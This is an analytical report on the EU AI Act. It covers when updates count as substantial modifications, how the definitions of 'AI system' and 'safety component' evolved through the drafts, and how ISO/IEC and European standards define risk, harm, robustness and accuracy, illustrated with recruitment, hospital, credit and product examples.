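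The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act includes 67 practical examples, according to its announcement *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Providers of AI systems have nothing comparable. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline for them, although another set in the same list is due by August 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission planned to write the modification guidelines during 2026, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published even a draft on modification.

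### Four changes to a recruitment tool

In a CERRE paper, Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg applied the definition to several hypothetical cases. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The views are Schnurr's own, but these companies have an interest in how often an update requires a new assessment.

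In the main case, a retailer buys a tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's human resources department then also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification that would make the retailer the provider, since evaluating employees for promotion is a separate high-risk use and nobody validated the model on the new data.

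Schnurr then describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether they are substantial. The wording of the Act supports some answers better than others.

Suppose the retailer's only change is to use the tool for all its vacancies, including those for accountants. A system's intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states in its documents. Ranking accountants is therefore a new purpose if the vendor's documents specify entry-level retail jobs, but not if they specify job applicants in general. The tool ranks people against a competency profile and accountants need a different one, so the retailer would have a fairly weak argument that it changed the applicants and not the system.

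Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool's performance may shift slightly for some demographic groups. If the vendor's first assessment included the retraining schedule and limits on how far the results for each group could move, retraining within those limits is not a substantial modification. Without such a plan, any retraining that shifts the results for women or older applicants arguably affects compliance.

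The retailer might instead use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. No code or training data would change, but if the new weights favoured uninterrupted employment, applicants who had taken parental leave would rank lower. The vendor foresaw that customers would change the settings, since it built the page, but it may never have tested this combination. A sensible regulator would treat only the tested range of settings as foreseen. Article 3(23) doesn't require that reading, so a vendor could argue that an untested setting was foreseen.

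The case for a new assessment is strongest when the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, and the rule for systems that keep learning doesn't fit, because replacing a model isn't learning. Even if the vendor had mentioned the upgrade in its first assessment, it couldn't have assessed a model that didn't exist yet. But it could have committed to tests that any new model must pass, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. It would then have to run those tests on the new model, but wouldn't need a new conformity assessment.

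### When an update affects another system

CERRE's second case concerns a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. A risk score estimates each patient's chance of dying or having major complications within 30 days of an operation. An anaesthesia adviser uses the score to suggest doses. A ward monitor uses it to raise the alarm sooner for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones, so that nurses get fewer false alarms. A bed planner uses the monitor's output to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

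The vendor of the risk score recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this update in advance, so the change is probably not substantial. But the vendors of the anaesthesia adviser and the ward monitor validated their products with the old scores. Suppose the old version put an 80-year-old woman's risk at 12%, the new version puts it at 8%, and the hospital classes anything above 10% as high. The ward monitor now treats her as low-risk and waits longer before raising the alarm. Even if 8% is the better estimate, the monitor's vendor chose its alarm limits for the patients whom the old version classed as low-risk, a group that excluded her.

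Article 3(23) doesn't require anyone to test the new combination, because the risk score's vendor planned its change and nobody changed the ward monitor. But an authority could treat the whole chain as one system, in which case the update might be an unforeseen change to it. The hospital would then probably be the provider and would have to assess four products whose inner workings it may not know.

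More practically, the monitor's vendor could state in its instructions which version of the risk score it tested. The hospital would then know to ask before accepting the update. The Act's monitoring duties also cover interactions between AI systems where relevant, but monitoring would reveal the problem only after some alarms had come late.

### How much a broad first assessment saves

In most of these cases, whether a changed system must be assessed again depends on what the provider wrote in its first assessment. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because fewer changes will fall outside a broadly defined scope.

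A provider that does this honestly has more testing to do at the start. A vendor that assesses its ranker for one type of job with one set of weights has one configuration to test, but covering 20 types of job and 10 sets of weights means testing 200, with suitable data for every type of job. A broad assessment therefore mostly moves the testing to an earlier date. A provider can avoid the work by listing many possible changes without testing them, which is a real danger for recruitment tools because no outside body checks the assessment before they go on sale. Even careful testing goes out of date, because a provider testing a ranker in 2027 can't use applications from 2030.

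If every update required a new assessment, a vendor that discovered its ranker was marking down older applicants might put off fixing it. CERRE therefore recommends that routine updates should normally not count as substantial, which would also suit its corporate members. The argument is sound, but it is weaker for recruitment tools, because their providers assess the tools themselves and can skip tests that a change doesn't affect.

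CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. If each of twelve monthly updates lowers a ranker's accuracy for one group by half a percentage point, no single update looks important, but accuracy for that group falls by six points over the year. Article 3(23) refers to "a change" in the singular, so without such a check a provider could argue that each update should be judged alone.

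The most workable reading is that a provider has foreseen a change only if its first assessment states how far performance may move from its level at that assessment, rather than from its level after the latest update. Providers could then update as often as they liked, but would have to test the updated system to know whether it was still within the limits.

### Modified general-purpose models

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵, so a company that uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a provider and one that uses 8 × 10²⁴ does not. The new provider's duties cover only its own modification.

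Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original took, because many developers keep the figure secret. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines give two fallback values:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of 10²⁵, if the original model has systemic risk;
- about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of 10²³, if it is any other general-purpose model.

These values can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on modifying the model that took 3 × 10²⁵. If the company knows the original figure, the threshold is 10²⁵, so it has no provider's duties. If it doesn't, the lower fallback value applies and it becomes a provider. The company's duties therefore depend partly on what the original developer discloses.

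Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below all of these thresholds. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, training a model with a hundred billion parameters on another billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the lower fallback value. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The compute rule is only indicative, and CERRE notes that the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The definition for high-risk systems depends on a change's effects instead of its size, which makes it better suited to catching small but harmful changes, but also harder to apply.

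A company that uses its modified model only for internal processes can often rely on the exemption in recital 97. CERRE points out that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, which strengthens the argument that the Act covers internal use of the most advanced models.

### Systems already on sale

High-risk systems already on sale when the new rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the European Union's 2026 law, this grace period applies to a "type and model" of system rather than to each copy.

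The idea comes from physical goods such as washing machines, where units of the same model are nearly identical. It is less clear what counts as a unit of a ranker that runs on the vendor's servers, or whether a version adapted for one customer is still the same type and model. According to Orrick, the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act treats software variants with different components, configurations or functions as distinct products. If authorities applied that approach to AI, a customised ranker first sold in 2028 would need the full assessment even if the standard version didn't.

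The condition about design is also loosely worded. Recital 39 first requires that the design "remains unchanged" but then ends the grace period only after a "significant change". The amended Article 111(2) also refers to significant changes, so minor ones probably don't end the grace period. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system may have no conformity assessment under the Act to show which changes its provider foresaw. Monthly retraining of an older ranker could count as a normal part of its design or as a series of changes to it.

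The grace period gives providers a reason not to change old systems. If a provider redesigns its ranker to remove a bias and the change is significant, it must comply with all the high-risk rules, while a competitor that leaves the same bias in place need not. The Cyber Resilience Act is more lenient. A manufacturer that substantially modifies a product from before the Act's rules apply does not have to bring the whole product into compliance.

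The European Union also changed which systems qualify. The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. In *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, written before the amendment was final, Slaughter and May expected that date to stay even though the high-risk rules would start later. The final text instead ties the cut-off to the date when those rules apply, which for recruitment tools is 2 December 2027. A ranker first sold to private employers in October 2026 therefore doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, whereas under the old wording it would have had to meet them from December 2027.

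## Drafting records of the EU AI Act: "AI system" and "safety component"

An EU law usually starts as a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a negotiating position, or mandate, and then agree on a common text. Comparing these versions shows which products the legislators meant to include or exclude when they changed a definition. The EU AI Act went through this process between 2021 and 2024, and again for its 2026 amendment. The first round produced the definition of "AI system", which determines whether the Act covers a piece of software. The second rewrote the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI built into a regulated product, such as a lift, is high-risk.

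### "AI system": from a list of techniques to "infers"

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system by the techniques its developers used. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the term covered software developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the list as technology changed.

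The third group made the definition very broad. A program that plans delivery routes uses search and optimisation, and a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to past sales uses a statistical approach, so both were arguably AI systems. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), the main criticism of the list was that it covered so much conventional software. Others feared that it would miss future techniques, or that the European Commission couldn't update it fast enough.

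In its December 2022 version, the Council removed the annex and defined an AI system as one that infers how to achieve its objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The definition no longer included the statistical group, but the recitals restored part of it by listing logistic regression as a machine learning technique. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a missed loan payment, from a weighted sum of inputs.

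Parliament's June 2023 version followed the OECD's wording and mentioned neither techniques nor inference. It covered any machine-based system that operated with some autonomy and generated outputs that influenced its environment. Those words alone would cover much ordinary software, so Parliament relied on a recital about learning, reasoning and modelling to exclude simpler programs.

The final Act's definition of "AI system" combines Parliament's "machine-based system" with the Council's "infers". Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, but it includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so an expert system that reasons from encoded medical facts can qualify. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) treats whether a system infers *how* to arrive at its outputs as the crucial question.

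The European Commission approved the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The software they exclude from the definition includes basic data processing, such as a dashboard that summarises sales; programs built on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches possible moves and scores them by a fixed rule; and simple forecasts based on a historical average. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission has promised to update them as new cases arise.

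The table applies each version to five kinds of software. Some of the answers are debatable because the drafts left a lot to the recitals.

| Software | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that ranks job applicants | In | In | In | In |
| Expert system that reasons from medical facts | In | In | Probably in | In |
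| Credit scorecard using logistic regression | In | In | Probably in | Disputed |
| Chess program with a fixed scoring rule | In | Unclear | Unclear | Out |
| Dashboard that averages sales | Arguably in | Out | Probably out | Out |

### The credit scorecard

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so if a bank's credit scorecard counts as an AI system, its provider will normally have to test it for accuracy and bias. If it doesn't, the Act requires no testing, although banking and anti-discrimination law still apply.

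During the European Commission's consultation on the guidelines, industry representatives repeatedly doubted that logistic regression should count as AI. The guidelines seem to exclude it, but the reasoning is hard to follow. Paragraph 42 excludes systems used to improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". According to the paragraph, these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Yet recital 12 of the Act describes the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published a complaint, *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), within a day of the guidelines' release.

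Poretschkin shows how much could depend on the answer by building two scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers. Both give a borrower points for factors such as income and past late payments, and both use logistic regression to set the final weights. For the first scorecard, an algorithm also chose where to divide each variable into bands and which variables to include. For the second, people made those choices after studying tables of default rates. The scorecards were almost equally good at separating borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.852 and the second 0.850. For one measure of late payments, the two methods produced the same bands.

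The first scorecard is probably an AI system, because the data determined its structure as well as its weights. The second is an AI system only if fitting weights to data is enough to qualify. So a bank might avoid the AI Act's tests by having its staff set the bands by hand, with almost no effect on who gets a loan.

The better argument is that the definition covers the second scorecard, although the drafting record doesn't settle the question. The Council introduced "infers" and regarded logistic regression as machine learning, which suggests that the word was meant to cover it. The final recital no longer names the method, and a bank could argue that the legislators left it out on purpose. But Recital 12 refers to deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which is what fitting a regression does, and the entry on creditworthiness would lose much of its effect if it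 excluded the method that lenders commonly use.

### What changed in "safety component"

Under Article 6(1), AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product requires third-party assessment.

Under the 2024 wording of Article 3(14), a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The Act didn't explain what a safety function was. The European Union's 2026 law keeps both alternatives but defines the first. A component now has a safety function if the provider means it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. It also adds three paragraphs to Article 6:

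- Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) includes any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, despite Article 6(1a).
- Article 6(1c) is about the product. If a product needs outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference, it no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1).

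According to Recital 7, the legislators changed the definition because the old one wasn't clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and therefore risked extending the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The recital also leaves it to the provider to determine the intended purpose, and states that AI doesn't fulfil a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

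### Who proposed which words

The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 did not change the definition of "safety component". The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, also left it unchanged, and its only additions to the list of definitions concerned company size. Twenty-one member states then sent comments. In *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark wanted the extension of deadlines to remain the main objective, and Finland opposed additions that could delay the law. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), still without a new definition of "safety component".

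The changes to Article 6 began in Parliament, which adopted its amendments on 26 March. One would have limited safety components to AI that a product needs in order to comply with EU safety requirements. Another contained nearly the same list of exclusions as the final Article 6(1a), but applied it only where a failure "would not directly create risks to health or safety".

Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). A table dated the next day, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets the three institutions' positions beside the draft agreement. Article 6(1c) and the new wording of Article 3(14) appear only in the agreement column, so both must have come out of the negotiations. The table doesn't identify who suggested them.

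The negotiators also dropped two limits that Parliament had wanted, the requirement that the product need the AI in order to comply and the word "directly". If a maintenance tool fails to flag a worn part, an accident usually happens only if a technician misses it too. Parliament's wording would have given the tool's provider a good argument that the risk was indirect. Article 6(1b) is not limited to direct risks, so the final text is stricter than Parliament's on this point.

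Member states' representatives confirmed the compromise on 13 May, Parliament adopted it on 16 June, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May, so any advice in them on safety components needs checking against the wording that became law in July.

### A lift, a toy and a factory camera

Neither version of the definition has governed a product assessment, because the high-risk rules for AI in products don't apply until August 2028. The drafts show what the legislators intended and what the law would require, but there are no figures for comparing testing under the two wordings. Applying both versions to the same products can show only how the legal requirements differ.

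A lift might use AI to predict when its doors, motor and brake will need servicing. EU lift law requires an outside body to assess the lift whatever software it contains. If the AI is a safety component, that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements, such as accuracy and robustness. Under the 2024 wording, the manufacturer could hardly be sure whether the AI was a safety component, because maintenance is partly about safety and nobody had defined a safety function.

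Under the 2026 wording, whether the AI is a safety component depends on what it is for and what happens when it is wrong. If technicians still inspect the lift's brake on a fixed schedule and the AI only helps to avoid breakdowns, it isn't a safety component, and the lift needs only its ordinary assessment. If the manufacturer designs the AI to replace the fixed inspections, it is a safety component, because a missed warning could leave a worn brake in service. The outside body must then assess the AI as well.

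A talking doll that answers children's questions over Wi-Fi comes under both toy law and radio equipment law. Radio law can require an outside assessment because of how the doll uses the radio spectrum. Under the 2024 wording, that requirement could satisfy the second condition of Article 6(1), so the doll's AI could become high-risk partly because the doll uses radio. Article 6(1c) removes that possibility. Toy law can still require an outside examination, for example where no harmonised standard covers the toy's hazards. In that case, the AI's classification depends on whether its failure would endanger a child. A doll that encourages a five-year-old to put a coin in a socket plausibly endangers the child, so calling its AI "user assistance" wouldn't exempt it.

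Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) preserves this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also follows standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The doll's manufacturer could then avoid an outside assessment but would still have to do the tests in those standards.

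The third product is a camera on a packaging machine that rejects boxes with crooked labels. It isn't a safety component under either wording, since a crooked label doesn't hurt anyone, and Article 6(1a) confirms this. If the same camera checks car brake discs for cracks, a missed crack could cause a crash. This check is related to safety, so the exclusion for "non-safety related" aspects of quality control doesn't apply. Both wordings leave some doubt about whether danger to a future driver counts, or only danger to people near the machine.

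Before the amendment, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would have applied to the brake-disc camera if it was a safety component and the machine needed outside assessment, which many machines don't need. Those requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery.

### Whether Article 6(1b) cancels Article 6(1a)

For most products, Article 6(1a) excludes only systems that have no safety purpose and whose failure would endanger nobody, and these weren't safety components anyway. A system used solely for non-safety purposes has no safety function under the new definition, and if its failure would endanger somebody, Article 6(1b) brings it back into the class. The European Parliament's announcement of the deal fits this reading. It said that products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance would escape automatic high-risk duties if a failure creates no health or safety risk.

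The definition of a safety function does most to narrow the term "safety component". Suppose a lift's software spreads passengers between cars to shorten waiting times, and this also prevents overcrowding. Under the 2024 wording, an assessor could have found that the software fulfilled a safety function in practice. Now only its intended purpose counts, and that is to shorten waiting times. If a software failure would also be harmless, because a separate sensor still stops an overloaded lift, the software is not a safety component.

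Article 6(1a) may also affect systems that can damage property. The definition of a safety component mentions property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A provider could therefore argue that an optimisation system stays excluded if its failure could ruin goods but not injure anyone. An authority could reply that a system capable of such damage isn't used solely for non-safety purposes.

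The words "would endanger" don't specify how likely the harm must be or whether a backup makes a failure harmless. A provider therefore can't properly claim the exclusion without some analysis of what happens when its AI fails. But the Act's duty to document a decision that a system isn't high-risk applies to the uses in Annex III, not to AI in products, so a manufacturer that skips the analysis may leave no record of the omission.

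### Moving machinery to sector law

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, such as lifts and toys, alongside the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only through the product law. Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws in Section A to Section B. The Council's mandate did not include this change, and disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal that had been expected in late April. The final law moves only the machinery law to Section B.

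For the other eleven laws, the negotiators agreed on a narrower change, which requires the European Commission to specify by August 2027 where manufacturers may skip particular AI Act requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection. Parliament's version would have exempted lifts, toys and medical devices from the Act's direct requirements, regardless of how "safety component" was defined.

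The definition still matters for machinery. Article 6(1) continues to apply to products in Section B. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these will cover systems that are high-risk under that article. A narrow reading of "safety component" would therefore also reduce what machine manufacturers have to test under the Machinery Regulation.

The case for the move is that manufacturers shouldn't have to follow two sets of rules for one machine. Parliament adopted this argument in its draft recital, warning of legal uncertainty, higher costs and competitive disadvantages "without providing additional benefits" for safety or fundamental rights. On this view, a company that already assesses the risks of a robot arm's emergency stop would gain little from assessing them again under the AI Act. But according to recital 37 of the 2026 law, manufacturers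 can already include the AI assessment in their existing risk and quality management. The duplication was probably smaller than Parliament suggested, although two laws with different definitions do cost more to follow than one.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the move. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that machinery law deals with physical safety and wasn't designed for the full range of risks from AI. AI in a machine can also set the pace of work, allocate tasks and monitor workers, and these effects may be harder to catch if a manufacturer describes the system as optimisation or quality control. Annex III partly addresses this objection by separately listing AI that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their individual behaviour. But it doesn't clearly cover a machine that speeds up the line for everyone. If the faster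 pace exhausts workers without causing an obvious danger, the manufacturer could call the system performance optimisation and fairly argue that it isn't a safety component.

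## Drafting records of ISO/IEC and European standards: "risk" and the properties to be tested

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and to make their systems accurate and robust. It defines "risk" but not "accuracy" or "robustness", and it leaves most details of testing to standards. ISO and IEC write international AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. CEN and CENELEC write European ones in JTC 21, including those meant to bring a presumption of conformity with the Act. The two committees define "risk" differently, so a provider may test for different things depending on which committee's standards it follows.

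### How a committee fixes a term

ISO 704, the international standard on terminology work, gives the basic rules for writing definitions. A drafter names the wider class a concept belongs to and adds only the features that set it apart. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards, defines a hazard in this way as a "potential source of harm". A definition must also be able to replace its term wherever the term occurs.

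CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) follows this substitution rule when it copies definitions from the AI Act. It drops "means a" from the start of each definition and records the change in a source line. It also cuts the end of the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions, partly for the same reason. The deleted passage included the rule that such testing doesn't count as release if it meets certain conditions. That rule still applies because it is in the Act, but an engineer who reads only the standard won't find it.

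Definitions go in the "Terms and definitions" clause and must not contain requirements. Drafters can add notes to entry below a definition to explain the term, and these notes can affect what a provider tests. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse doesn't mention intent, but a note in prEN 18228 adds that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A vendor that has tested its CV ranker only for recruiters' honest mistakes would therefore also have to consider a recruiter who sets the filters to keep out older applicants.

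The scope clause of prEN 18228 excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" from the whole document. Under the same clause, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels.

Verbs have fixed meanings too. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a provider can ignore every "should" and still conform. "May" gives permission, while "can" expresses a possibility. The Act describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which JTC 21 changed to "can exhibit". The new wording sounds as if every AI system must be able to adapt, which would exclude a ranker whose parameters never change. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a quality management standard reproduced in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), adds a note to rule out that reading. The risk management draft makes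 the same change without the note. A vendor would gain little from the missing note, since the Act's own wording determines which systems the law covers.

### Two definitions of "risk"

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO 31000 and its definition. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, uses a shorter version, the "effect of uncertainty".

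The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51 and many product safety standards use almost the same words. Under this definition, a risk cannot be positive, and a harm counts whether or not it affects the organisation's plans.

Suppose an employer uses a CV ranker on 10,000 applications a year to fill 500 jobs. Two hundred applicants use a CV layout that the ranker's text extraction software garbles, and the ranker wrongly rejects 60 of them. The employer still fills its 500 jobs with equally good people, so the effect on its objectives is close to zero. The fault adds only 0.6 percentage points to the error rate across all applications. But an applicant who uses that layout has a 30% chance of being wrongly rejected because of it, and if blind applicants often use it, the fault may amount to discrimination.

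The table lists tests that each definition would call for if the provider applied it to this ranker.

| What the provider examines | Risk as an effect on the employer's objectives | Risk as harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often recruiters accept the ranker's suggestions | How often the ranker rejects suitable applicants |
| Unusual CVs | Whether they delay hiring | Whether the ranker misreads the CVs of a particular group |
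| Bias | The likely cost of lawsuits and bad publicity | Error rates by sex, age and disability, even if nobody would sue |
| Misuse | Leaks of confidential data | What happens if recruiters treat the score as an automatic cut-off |
| Benefits | Time and money saved | No test needed |

An unfair rejection is also a risk under ISO 31000 if the employer has made fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. But organisations choose their own objectives, so under ISO 31000 the amount of bias testing depends partly on how much the employer cares about bias, whereas under the Act's definition it depends on how likely and severe the harm is.

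The Act's definition still leaves the provider a lot of freedom. Since prEN 18228 sets no acceptable level of risk, two vendors could measure the same 30% rejection rate, and one could fix the software while the other tried to justify leaving it unchanged. The second vendor would need objective criteria for that decision, and an authority could challenge them.

### Why Europe did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

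*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, explains why adopting an existing international standard was not enough for JTC 21, though it would have saved several years. Existing ISO/IEC work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC standards also often deal with how an organisation is run, while the Act regulates products, and an organisation with excellent procedures can still sell a ranker that fails blind applicants.

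The JRC adds that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. That rules out ISO/IEC 23894, however it defines risk. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but the European Commission found it unsuitable as the quality management standard under Article 17 of the Act. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'", as well as in the overall objective.

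The two definitions explain only part of the mismatch. Article 17 requires a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, and a comparison by BSI (2026), the British standards body, found that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 supplies one. Replacing the definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 would not have filled that gap.

JTC 21 also changed the meaning of "quality". In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements, and a note contrasts this with ISO 9001, which includes customers' expectations. A ranker that recruiters find slow and irritating could therefore count as high quality under the draft if it complied with the law. The table of contents still lists a clause on risks to the functioning of the quality management system. That clause resembles one in ISO's template for management standards, and "risk"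 there can hardly mean harm to an applicant.

CEN and CENELEC circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard until February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). But they don't intend it to become a harmonised standard, so certification under it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

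### How the European drafts changed "harm"

When risk is defined in terms of harm, the definition of harm determines which risks a provider must look for. The AI Act doesn't define harm, so JTC 21 had to write a definition for prEN 18228, and its other standards borrow from that draft.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took its definition of harm from an early version of prEN 18228. The definition covered damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, and "damage to property or the environment". By May 2026, JTC 21 had narrowed the definition. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft logging standard prEN 18229-1, quotes the newer version, in which harm means damage to people's health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure is now covered in a note and counts only when it can lead to one of those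 two harms.

Suppose an AI safety component controls a heating network, and a fault could cause the pipes in an empty warehouse to freeze and burst. Under the October definition, the provider would have to estimate the probability and severity of that damage and probably test for it. Under the May definition, the provider could leave that damage out of its assessment if nobody could get hurt. The warehouse's owner might argue that the EU Charter protects property as a fundamental right, but it is debatable whether a burst pipe "interferes" with that right.

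The definition also affects logging. If the harm in any hazardous situation is irreversible, the draft on logging requires the provider to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. Permanent damage to property alone would have triggered this requirement under the older definition but arguably doesn't under the newer one.

The most likely reason for the change is Article 9 of the Act, which requires risk management for health, safety and fundamental rights and doesn't mention property. However, the narrower definition causes a problem elsewhere in prEN 18228. The draft copies the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes "serious harm to property or the environment", and cross-refers to its own definition of harm. Under the substitution rule, the phrase would refer to serious damage to people's health to property, which makes no sense. On a sensible reading,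 a burst pipe in an empty warehouse could be an incident that the provider has to report but not a risk that it had to test for.

Another change widens the definition of a substantial modification. Where the Act refers to compliance with the high-risk requirements, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 refers to "applicable regulatory requirements", which it defines as including at least the whole AI Act. A note presents this as a rephrasing, and the logging draft repeats it. Read literally, the new wording would also cover a change that affects only a ranker's compliance with another law, such as data protection law. The Act takes precedence, so no authority could demand a new conformity assessment on that basis, but a provider that followed the standard closely might carry one out.

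These comparisons concern drafts. JTC 21 revised the terms clause of EN 18286 after October 2025. The logging draft confirms this by quoting the later definition of "traceability", which has a different number and slightly different wording. The October text is good evidence of what the drafters wanted at the time, but weaker evidence of what EN 18286:2026 requires.

### "Robustness" and "accuracy"

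ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". A system whose performance is stable but poor can count as robust under this definition. Suppose ranker A makes the right decision on 60% of both clean and badly scanned CVs, while ranker B does so on 90% of the clean ones and 80% of the badly scanned ones. A is more robust, although B is better on both kinds of CV. A robustness test is therefore of little use without an accuracy test.

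Nobody can test a system under every possible circumstance, so a test covers only the circumstances chosen for it. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, offers several methods. Formal methods prove mathematically that the output stays within limits for every input in a specified range. Statistical methods use samples; a tester could, for example, reword 1,000 CVs without changing their content and count how many move more than ten places in the system's ranking. Neither kind of method determines how wide the range should be or how many places are too many.

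ISO/IEC 25059, which defines a quality model for AI systems, replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", roughly the degree to which a system gives correct results. If a system that ranks applicants takes a minute instead of a second when 5,000 people apply at once, its performance falls but its correctness doesn't. A tester using ISO/IEC 22989 would therefore have reason to run a load test, while one using ISO/IEC 25059 could treat speed as a separate property.

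The AI Act describes robustness differently, as resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. ISO/IEC 22989 plainly covers a test of rewording. The Act is better read as requiring one too, because two descriptions of the same experience are inconsistent inputs in an ordinary sense. But a provider could argue that it doesn't, since an applicant who describes the same job in different words has made no error. A harmonised standard could settle the question by stating whether the test is required.

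Accuracy has a similar problem. If 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everybody is 95% accurate but finds none of the suitable applicants. The JRC accepts that no standard can prescribe a metric and a threshold for every system. It wants harmonised standards to set criteria for choosing them, so that a provider has to show why its metric suits the risks. Under such criteria, the vendor of this tool could hardly justify reporting only its accuracy.

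The European standard meant to do this was prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness that JTC 21 was about to send to the European Commission in February 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed that number for a draft on transparency and included no general draft on accuracy and robustness. The sheet covers only major projects, so JTC 21 may have moved the material elsewhere instead of abandoning it.

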